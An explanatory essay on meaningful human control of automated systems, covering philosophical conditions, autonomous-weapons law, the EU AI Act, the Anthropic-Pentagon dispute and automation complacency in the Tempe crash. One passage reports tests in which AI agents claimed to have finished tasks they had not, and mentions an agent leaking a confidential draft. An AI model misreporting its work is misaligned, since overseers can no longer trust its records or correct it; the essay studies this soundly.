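*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) describes a car that can complete a whole trip by itself, although its driver must supervise it throughout. The manufacturer's advertising emphasises what the car can do alone. The driver need not touch the wheel, and the car doesn't check whether the driver is paying attention. Suppose the car also cannot recognise roadworks, and nobody has told the driver this.

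On an ordinary motorway, the car slows when the lorry in front slows, so it responds to the reasons for braking that usually arise. When people are working on the road, the reason to slow is much stronger, but the car continues at full speed. The driver is also part of the system and could brake, but doesn't know that roadworks need special attention. The car and driver together therefore fail the tracking condition.

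The driver expects to take the blame for a crash but doesn't know what the car cannot do. An engineer at the manufacturer knows, but assumes that drivers will cope and are responsible for crashes. If nobody else understands both the car's limits and who is responsible for a crash, tracing fails as well. If a manager knew about the fault, knew that buyers had not heard about it and realised who would deserve the blame, the crash would trace to the manager, but the car would still fail to track.

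The result for the engineer depends on how generously we read "in a position to understand". Almost any engineer could work out, on reflection, that people might blame the designers of a dangerous car. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven seem to require more, because they say that a weapon may be outside meaningful control if commanders don't actually feel that its actions are theirs.

A driverless shuttle in its own fenced lane can do better, even if it could not cope with cyclists or pedestrians on an open road. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for such vehicles, because changing the surroundings can remove the situations a machine handles badly. The shuttle stops at stations, keeps its distance from the shuttle ahead and brakes for anything on the track. A safety manager knows its limits and accepts responsibility for running it. The shuttle plausibly meets both conditions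 even though nobody is driving it.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' other main example is an AI hiring system that scores recorded job interviews by relating facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice to traits such as creativity. Its developers trained it on current employees' interviews and annual evaluations, and neither candidates nor employers get an explanation of the scores. Suppose a manager has to approve every hire and just signs off on the recommendations. The manager is in the loop for each decision but cannot tell whether the system has found creative people or only people who talk like the existing staff. If nobody else can tell either, the system fails the tracing condition even though a manager approves every hire. It also fails tracking if the scores depend on accent or manner instead of competence.

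### The responsibility gap

Much of the interest in these conditions comes from the responsibility gap, a problem that the philosopher Andreas Matthias raised in 2004. When an ordinary machine works as specified, its operator is responsible for what it does, and when it is faulty, the manufacturer may be. But a machine that learns can behave in ways that neither could predict or control. It seems unfair to blame them, and blaming the machine makes little sense. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible for what they do. Robert Sparrow later applied the argument to weapons, arguing that war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths.

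Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven respond by looking at earlier decisions. Modern airliners have collision-avoidance systems that can swerve the aircraft in an emergency. Pilots can override these systems but defer to them by default. If a pilot finds, too late, that the system prevents the right manoeuvre, the pilot may be responsible for not having checked it beforehand. Pilots also rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, so responsibility may trace to one of them instead. Designers must make such checks reasonably easy. If a machine has learned something that nobody can understand, though, responsibility can't be traced to anyone and the machine fails the condition, which is a reason not to use it yet.

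In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) deny that responsibility gaps exist. On their definition, there is a gap only if blame is fitting for something a machine did but no human can be blamed. They argue that some harms are accidents, for which no blame is fitting, and that in other cases people are indirectly to blame. *The risks of autonomous machines* (Hindriks and Veluwenkamp 2023) lists designers, manufacturers and regulators among the people who might be. This is close to what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say about tracing, so the two sides disagree less about particular cases than about what the problem is.

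Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe the problem as a "control gap", a mismatch between the causal control an agent has and the moral control it ought to have or imitate. A self-driving car determines its own path but may not respond to moral considerations, which is dangerous whether or not anyone can be blamed after a crash. They propose four remedies: meaningful human control, safety engineering, social control and giving machines moral agency. They seem right about what matters most before an accident, since knowing whom to blame doesn't make a car safer.

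Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, proposes replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with two others: difficulty in finding out who is to blame, and misaligned control. The distinction is useful for AI agents without an obvious owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers an agent whose owner hides behind anonymous shell companies, and another that keeps running after its owner dies. The hidden owner may be fully to blame but hard to find. When the owner has died, everyone may know who set the agent up, but there may be nobody left to correct it.

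### Turning the conditions into designs

The most common complaint about meaningful human control is that it is too vague to use. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, finds that the philosophical concept does not yet give engineers explicit enough guidance, and that attempts to apply it have diverged. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, report that meaningful human control still has no universally accepted definition. The tracking condition can also look too demanding, because no machine responds to every moral reason that might arise. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only sufficient responsiveness and let the context determine how much is sufficient, which makes the condition achievable but also vaguer.

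In 2020, Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio made "relevant reasons" more definite for cars by ordering them by their distance from the action. A driver's intention to turn right is a proximal reason, simple and close to the action. The plan to get home safely is more distal, and society's values are more distal still. A car can respond perfectly to proximal reasons, such as when to brake or merge, and still drive in a way that defeats the plan to get home safely.

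Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues translate tracking and tracing into four properties that designers can work towards:

- The system has an explicit moral operating domain, which covers what it ought to do as well as what it can do, and it stays within that domain. A hammer can be a weapon, but that is outside its moral domain.
- People and machines have compatible pictures of the task and of each other's abilities. A driver and a car that each take the other to be in charge do not.
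- People have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility. Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability.
- Explicit links connect the machine's actions to people who are aware of their moral responsibility. People know this when they make a decision, and investigators can later work back from an outcome to the decisions behind it.

The car that cannot recognise roadworks does badly on all four. Its manufacturer never excluded roadworks from its operating domain, its driver misunderstands it and is responsible for more than he or she can do, and the engineer feels no responsibility for the outcome. The manufacturer could address these failures in turn by using map data to keep the system off affected roads, training buyers, having the car hand over control well before the roadworks, and recording who approved the system's release.

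Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider all four properties necessary for meaningful human control, but not sufficient. A system that completely lacks one is not under meaningful human control, but the properties come in degrees, and there is no general rule for how much of each is enough. The list is therefore more useful for finding faults in a design than for certifying it as controlled.

In 2019 the engineer Mary Cummings raised a different objection, that machines outperform people at some tasks, so it may be better to certify them for those tasks than to insist on human control. Calvert replies that whoever certifies a machine also exercises control over it, at a greater distance. This is fair, but it stretches the concept a long way. If certification counts, almost every properly tested machine is under some human control, and the useful question is how much control people have.

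### Responding to reasons and being steered

A more basic question is what sort of reason a system should respond to. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) distinguishes motivating reasons, the beliefs and desires that move someone to act, from normative reasons, the facts that count in favour of acting. A woman who wrongly expects rain has a motivating reason to carry an umbrella but no normative one. Several papers that apply the tracking condition have treated reasons as intentions or plans, but Veluwenkamp argues that the condition should concern normative reasons, because guidance control does. An addict's behaviour, for example, closely follows the addict's desires, but the addict lacks the ability to act on good reasons to stop.

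On this reading, the commander's unlawful weapon would seem to fail the tracking condition after all, since it ignores strong reasons not to attack.

Veluwenkamp then raises a difficulty for his own reading. Many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, treat reasons as agent-neutral, meaning that a reason for one person is a reason for everyone. If a child runs into the road, the driver, the designer and the regulator all have the same reason to want the car to stop. A car that stops tracks that reason, but this doesn't show which of them is responsible for the car. Veluwenkamp prefers to solve this by letting tracing alone determine who is responsible and keeping tracking as a requirement on how the system behaves.

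Tracking then looks less like control. A car that always did what there was most reason to do, but that nobody could redirect, would satisfy the tracking condition. If its designers understood it and accepted responsibility, it would satisfy tracing too. But nobody could correct it if it started to go wrong. A machine may even respond to reasons on its own account. Fischer and Ravizza also describe a weak form of responsiveness, in which a mechanism need only recognise and act on a sufficient reason in at least one alternative situation. *Against Coercion* (2026) adopts this weak standard for both people and machines, and suggests that current language models arguably show some responsiveness to reasons. Such responsiveness may be evidence of good judgement, but it doesn't give a person control over the machine.

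Control in the everyday sense also requires that the machine change what it does if the right person changes his or her mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want something similar, that a system's behaviour change with the moral reasons of the people who deploy it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues state the point more directly in their requirement of ability and authority, which includes a workable way to overrule the machine.

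Baum and colleagues respond to the problem of neutral reasons by appealing to roles. The head of a research group has a particular reason to protect her students' supervision time because she is their supervisor, so a system that tracks this reason is tracking hers. Designers and regulators also have role-based duties, so this approach may identify several people. Baum and colleagues accept this and hold that each can be fully answerable for the same harm.

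### A person at the moment of action

Some critics of autonomous weapons, including Peter Asaro, hold that control requires a human to make a "near-time decision" to start each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven attribute to Roorda the opposing view that commanders can keep control by planning properly beforehand, for instance under NATO's targeting procedures. They agree that a person can be in control from a distance in space and time, but they doubt that commanders currently understand autonomous weapons well enough to control them this way. A commander would have to judge, among other things, whether an enemy could tamper with the software and whether staff could switch the weapon off immediately.

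Giving up direct control can increase a person's control over the result. In *Responsibility beyond Control*, van de Poel and Sand cite Ezio Di Nucci's argument that people use autonomous technologies precisely to gain control. With anti-lock brakes, for example, the driver no longer sets the exact pressure on each wheel but can still steer during an emergency stop.

AI agents make it much harder to require human approval at every step. Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, with dozens of items an hour. If she had to approve each one, she might as well do the work herself. She could also approve every decision and miss a pattern she would reject. The agent may have a good reason to decline each meeting, while over a week most of the refusals fall on students who need supervision.

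They propose that she write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. It states the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, which considerations should guide it when the rules don't cover a case, and when it must hand a decision back to her. After each period of work, she looks for patterns in the record and revises the agenda. Here she might add that student requests take priority over journalists' requests. For this to work, the agent's behaviour must change when the agenda does.

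If the agent still leaks a confidential draft in a way that nobody could have foreseen, Baum and colleagues hold that she must answer for it, meaning that the people affected can demand an explanation, even if she did nothing wrong and deserves no blame. She could have taken precautions against leaks in general, if not against this one. This offers a way to close the responsibility gap without claiming that she was at fault.

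If she reviews the record afterwards, she can rebook declined meetings but cannot recall the leaked draft. The case for involving a person near the moment of action is therefore strongest when a mistake would be serious and irreversible. The agenda can require the agent to stop and ask in such situations, but this depends on the agent, or a separate safeguard, recognising them when they arise.

Baum and colleagues also concede that agendas and inspection records can create an illusion of control if people fill them in without changing anything. The records may also be unreliable. They cite tests in which agents reported finishing tasks that they had not finished. They conclude that high-risk uses should wait until developers can build agents whose work people can inspect and correct.

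## What human control do laws and treaties require?

Some legal rules on human control require only that a person take part in a decision. Others require that the person exercise judgement, be able to stop the machine, or answer for what it does. A manager who approves every recommendation without reading it satisfies the first kind of rule, but perhaps none of the others. The longest legal argument about these distinctions concerns autonomous weapons.

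### "Meaningful human control"

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the weapons debate in 2013. The group is named after the article of a 1977 treaty that requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. It started from the premises that a machine applying force with no human control is unacceptable, and that an operator who merely presses a button when prompted is not in control. The word "meaningful" was meant to exclude the second case. Because the phrase left much else undefined, states could easily support it, but it was hard to write into law.

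The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps develop the laws of war, reached a similar position by considering what a weapon's user knows. The ICRC (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets without human intervention after someone activates it. The weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general target profile, such as the shape and heat of a tank. The ICRC (2021) pointed out that the user therefore doesn't choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike.

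The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* explains that in 2021 the organisation recommended binding rules to retain "sufficient human control and judgement". It proposed that states ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and strictly regulate the rest. Article 36 welcomed the call for new law and its proposed structure in *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*. By November 2026 the ICRC was using the campaigners' phrase, in a statement also called *Autonomous weapons* (2026).

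### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Both versions require weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive defines autonomous weapons much as the ICRC does, and includes those that an operator supervises and can override. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot.

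In a 2018 paper for the international talks on these weapons, the United States said that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because the right amount of judgement varies with the weapon and the situation. It also distinguished judgement over the use of force from manual control of the weapon. On this view, a captain who turns on a ship's missile defences for an hour, knowing what else is in the sky, exercises judgement even though nobody approves each interception.

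Other parts of the directive are more definite. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field. Supervised defences against sudden attacks on bases and ships are exempt from this review, and the 2023 revision extended the exemption to some defences of uncrewed vehicles. The deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent. The directive is internal policy, so the department can rewrite it.

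### What the Geneva text asks for

States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which they add protocols on particular weapons. From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts worked on the elements of a possible agreement. Its draft of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To achieve this, states should:

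- operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations;
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks;
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention, including through learning during use;
- make sure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.

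The "and/or" means that limits set beforehand could count as control. Suppose a commander sends a drone to look for enemy radars in a ten-kilometre square, allows it three strikes, and has it shut itself down after two hours. If the commander understands the drone and has checked the area, this could meet the draft's requirements even though nobody can recall the drone after launch. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the group's chair asked states in 2025 whether they accepted such indirect control. Turkey has since answered that the text doesn't require constant direct control or rule out autonomous functions within a mission that a person has authorised, according to a United Nations transcript of the group's closing session.

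The experts adopted their final report on the night of 4 September 2026. It affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, but *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on cuts. The final version drops references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

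States had already disagreed over those last four qualities. The chair had left them out of the December draft, and Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) called for their return. They were back in the text by July. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) then called them essential to making human control meaningful, but they were removed again weeks later. The loss is serious, because nobody can set sensible limits for a weapon without being able to predict its behaviour. But it is only partial, since the chair told a later meeting that people must still be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory talks.

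The definition of an autonomous weapon came out stronger. An early draft included a sentence covering weapons that need only nominal human input after activation, and Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) supported it as a way to close a loophole. The December draft dropped that sentence, but the chair said on the record at the closing session that the new definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A weapon that normally waits for approval but can also attack without it would therefore seem to count as autonomous. Defining autonomy by capability avoids a problem that scales of autonomy have with an AI agent whose user can switch off the approval step.

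States also disagree about whether the control clause adds anything to the law. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* notes that the chair had moved the clause from the part of the draft that restates existing law to the part on duties specific to these weapons. But Turkey accepted the final text on the understanding that "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard. Human Rights Watch had criticized the December draft for imposing a duty to ensure control without clearly prohibiting weapons that inherently lack it.

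### The Seventh Review Conference

The report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which ended on 21 November 2026. Political support for a treaty was broad by then. On 29 October, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge the CCW to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Halfway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), but JURIST, a legal news service, describes the same 98 as supporting one or being open to negotiating one.

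Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol on autonomous weapons. They proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee, suggested 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and held that existing law governs these weapons. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) works by consensus, so either country could block a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

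JURIST reports that the delegates instead gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. The group's previous mandate was only to formulate "elements of an instrument". The delegates postponed the main dispute, whether the instrument will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, until the drafting ends. Unless the CCW changes how it works, the states that prevented a treaty mandate in 2026 will be able to prevent a treaty in 2028. The conference's Swiss president called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. In September, Austria had warned that another mandate merely to deliberate would resolve nothing.

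### Is existing law enough?

The laws of war bind people and states whatever weapons they use. An attacker must distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage, and take precautions. Nobody can do this with a weapon whose effects they cannot foresee, so using an uncontrollable weapon is already unlawful. Defenders of existing law conclude that a special rule on control would add nothing in such cases and could do harm in others. Some incoming missiles arrive too fast for a person to approve each interception. A drone may come to recognise a tank more reliably than an exhausted gunner does, and a treaty that required a gunner to make the identification would then lead to more civilian deaths. Russia argued at the preparatory talks that autonomous weapons have major advantages under the laws of war. It agreed that human control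 is important for compliance, but wanted each state to choose what form that control takes. General principles have also outlasted many generations of weapons, while a treaty that describes the technology of 2027 could soon be out of date.

Supporters of a treaty accept these principles but doubt that a person can apply them far enough in advance. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that is a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but may be back in civilian use by the time the weapon detects it. The ICRC would therefore restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Existing law has no such restriction. A soldier can gain protection even faster than a bus can, by surrendering or being wounded. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant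 risk of violating the law. It also warns that such weapons, if states develop them, could end up in law enforcement, where human rights law allows force only as a last resort.

Existing law may also leave nobody to punish. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and a commander who reasonably expected the weapon to work may have had neither. Stop Killer Robots (2026) argues that meaningful accountability requires meaningful human control, which includes users' understanding of how the system functions. Austria also worries that states will interpret the law differently.

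The case for relying on existing law is convincing for weapons that nobody can predict, since both sides regard them as unlawful. It is much weaker on consistency, because if every state chooses its own form of control and judges its own compliance, one army can limit a hunting drone to ten minutes and another to two days, and both can call this human control. The case for a treaty is also weak where it supports a ban on targeting people. The ICRC's argument about surrender rests partly on what machines can recognise, which may improve, so a permanent ban also needs the moral claim that a machine should not select people to kill, however accurate it is. A treaty will also achieve less if the states that build these weapons don't join it.

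### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Civilian rules focus more on intervention. The ICRC (2019) noted that standards for industrial robots, autopilots and self-driving cars already set stringent requirements for supervision, intervention and deactivation. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, which exempts purely military systems, applies similar ideas to "high-risk" AI, including systems used in hiring, credit scoring and border control.

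Article 14 obliges a system's provider, usually its developer, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. Take the hiring system that scores recorded interviews. Its provider must enable the manager who oversees it to do five things, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate":

- **Understand its capacities and limits**, and monitor it for anomalies. The manager should probably know, for example, that its developers trained it only on existing staff.
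- **Remain aware of automation bias**, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes without adequate checking.
- **Interpret its output correctly.** A bare score for "creativity" would be hard to interpret without some account of what lies behind it.
- **Override it**, by deciding not to use it in a particular case or by disregarding or reversing its output.
- **Stop it**, with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. This is easy for hiring software but could be difficult for a surgical robot in the middle of an incision.

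The duty about automation bias looks the weakest, since a provider might try to meet it with a warning, and a manager who knows about the bias can still have it. Article 14 does not require the manager to catch any particular share of errors. Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

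Article 14 requires human confirmation only when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Legislators who consider this rule disproportionate can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

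Until then, people in the EU have a right under Article 22 of its data protection law, the GDPR, not to be subject to significant decisions that a machine makes alone, with some exceptions. Under regulators' guidance, a company cannot avoid this rule by adding a clerk who approves everything, although a literal reading of the article would allow it. In the SCHUFA case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further and held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

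The weapons rules and the civilian rules emphasise different kinds of control:

| Rule | Person in each decision | Judgement | Ability to intervene | Answerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Not required | Central requirement | Weapon must break off or ask if it cannot keep to its limits | Commanders and operators must act with care and within the law |
| Weapons draft, December 2025 | Not required | Required, to suit the context | Deactivation by a person or by the weapon itself | Explicit, for states and individuals |
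| AI Act, Article 14 | Only for remote biometric identification | Overseer must be able to interpret and disregard outputs | Central requirement | Left to other provisions |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Required for significant decisions, with exceptions | Token involvement is not enough | Right to human intervention under the main exceptions | Right to contest under the main exceptions |

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

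Under all these rules, a public authority decides how much autonomy a machine may have. The AI company Anthropic instead tried to set limits by contract, seeking assurances that the US military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February 2026 that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but accepted that such weapons might eventually prove important for national defence. Anthropic's limit on weapons was stricter than Directive 3000.09, which permits them after review.

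The government has a good argument that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide how a country fights. A company that can alter its model could change what a weapon does in the middle of a war. Anthropic can reply that a developer often knows best what its model cannot do, and that a commander who misjudges those limits isn't really in control. A supplier's refusal to sell for one purpose also leaves the government free to buy elsewhere. Congress could settle the matter with a law binding both the department and its suppliers.

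Courts have disagreed about whether the Pentagon's response was lawful. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Both cases were about whether the government could lawfully label the company a risk, so neither settles how much autonomy a weapon may have.

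## Does a person who must approve or watch really have control?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is based on the assumption that a competent person can watch a machine, notice when it goes wrong and step in. Requiring approval before a coding agent runs each command depends on a similar assumption, that the person reads the command before approving it. Researchers have tested both assumptions, with mostly discouraging results.

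### Why watching gets harder as machines get better

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of this problem, based mainly on industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator usually has to watch the machine and take over when it fails, and automation makes people worse at both.

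Watching an automatic controller is hard partly because faults become rare. If a controller fails once a year in a plant that five crews run in shifts, each crew will see a failure about once every five years. According to Bainbridge, vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. An alarm can detect faults instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A good controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a pipe leaks slowly, the controller opens a valve a little further each hour, and the flow looks normal until the valve can't open any further.

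Operators also lose skill. Experienced operators move a process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot and correct, so the process swings back and forth. An expert who has only watched for years may have become inexperienced again. Yet a person usually has to take over because something unusual has happened, which takes more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on former manual operators, whose successors would never have run a plant by hand.

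Recent evidence of this comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

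Even a skilled operator needs time to understand the situation. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over when an automatic controller fails doesn't have that time and has to act on very little information.

Bainbridge's last difficulty arises because a company often installs a computer to decide faster than a person can and to take more into account. The person supervising it then cannot check each decision in real time, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. She called this task impossible, which is too strong for some kinds of work. Someone who could not have written a program may still see that it prints the wrong total. But her description is accurate in any case where a mistake looks much like a good decision.

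The more reliable the automation, the less likely its supervisor is to notice a problem and intervene effectively, a pattern that *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* calls an "automation conundrum." For this reason, Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training people.

### What the experiments found

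Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives specialist advice, and then made the program fail. People who had been out of the loop took longer to make decisions afterwards and had less situation awareness, meaning knowledge of what is going on, what it means and what is likely to happen next. How much awareness they lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the program was working. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from working out an answer to passively receiving one.

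Eighteen experiments, nearly all from 1990 onwards, compared at least two degrees of automation in tasks such as air traffic control and running a simulated plant. Their results can be combined using Kendall's tau, which measures whether two rankings agree. Tau is +1 if performance improves with every increase in automation, −1 if performance gets worse with every increase, and 0 if there is no relation. While the automation worked, the average was +0.51, so more automation generally meant better results. When it broke down and people had to do the task by hand, the average was −0.34. Situation awareness (−0.29) and the workload people reported (−0.24) also tended to fall with more automation.

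The trade-off was steepest where the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that included this change, the average was +0.68 in normal operation and −0.90 after a breakdown, although the second figure seems to come from only two of the six. Choosing an action plausibly keeps a person's understanding of the situation fresh in a way that reading an analysis does not. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), an experiment with 30 people, suggests that carrying out the action matters too, because people recovered worse from failures when the machine had been doing it.

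These averages show the direction of the effect better than its size, because they are based on rankings that count a small but statistically significant difference as much as a large one. Most of the participants were also students, and Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict performance in any reasonably complex workplace. Still, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) found an effect in the same direction in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*. In their simulated air traffic control task, people dealt faster with conflicts the automation had missed if they had been using the lower degree of automation. Situation awareness probably explains only part of the effect, since *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which combines 87 studies, found that it was only moderately linked to performance.

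People can also fail while paying attention. Automation bias includes both acting on a machine's wrong advice and missing a problem because the machine gave no warning. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for the others. All 44 had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate its output critically, so the awareness that Article 14 calls for may do little to prevent such mistakes.

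### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The most detailed account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates the causes of accidents but does not assign legal blame. The NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds before the collision from the car's data and a camera facing Vasquez.

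| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle" | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Registers an emergency and holds off braking for one second, with no alert | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
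| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts to plan a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

Herzberg was not at a crossing, and Uber's engineers had not designed the system to expect pedestrians elsewhere. Each time the system reclassified her, it discarded the record of her movements and treated her as a new object, so it didn't predict that she would walk into the car's lane. The engineers had added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for nothing. They had also limited how hard the car could brake. If braking within that limit could not prevent a collision, the car would not brake hard just to soften the impact. Uber relied on the operator in these emergencies, but the car gave her a fifth of a second's warning.

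The operator could have acted without a warning. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and respond in time. The operator had been looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and had looked down 23 times in about the last three minutes. The NTSB concluded that her own phone, which was streaming a television show, had distracted her. Her lawyers later said that the phone playing the show was on the passenger seat and that she was looking at work messages on another phone.

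By then she had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself, and Uber's test fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. The NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", the poor monitoring that tends to develop when a machine seldom fails. Uber had made the risk worse about five months earlier by removing the second employee who used to sit in the passenger seat. Cameras faced its operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming perfect sensors. In the simulations, its braking system avoided her in 17 cases and cut the speed at impact to less than 10 mph in the other three.

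The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to deal with their complacency as contributing causes. It also listed where Herzberg crossed and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, a person who had only limited control over what happened can be blamed, usually the nearest operator. Elish compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The blame that falls on the operator protects the system and those who built it.

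Her main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were sending cooling water to the reactor because they thought it had too much water, when it was losing water through a stuck valve. The control room had no direct display of the reactor's water level, and the tank they used to estimate it stayed full. Managers had also ignored earlier problems with the filters, one of which had now clogged. Early newspaper headlines blamed human error.

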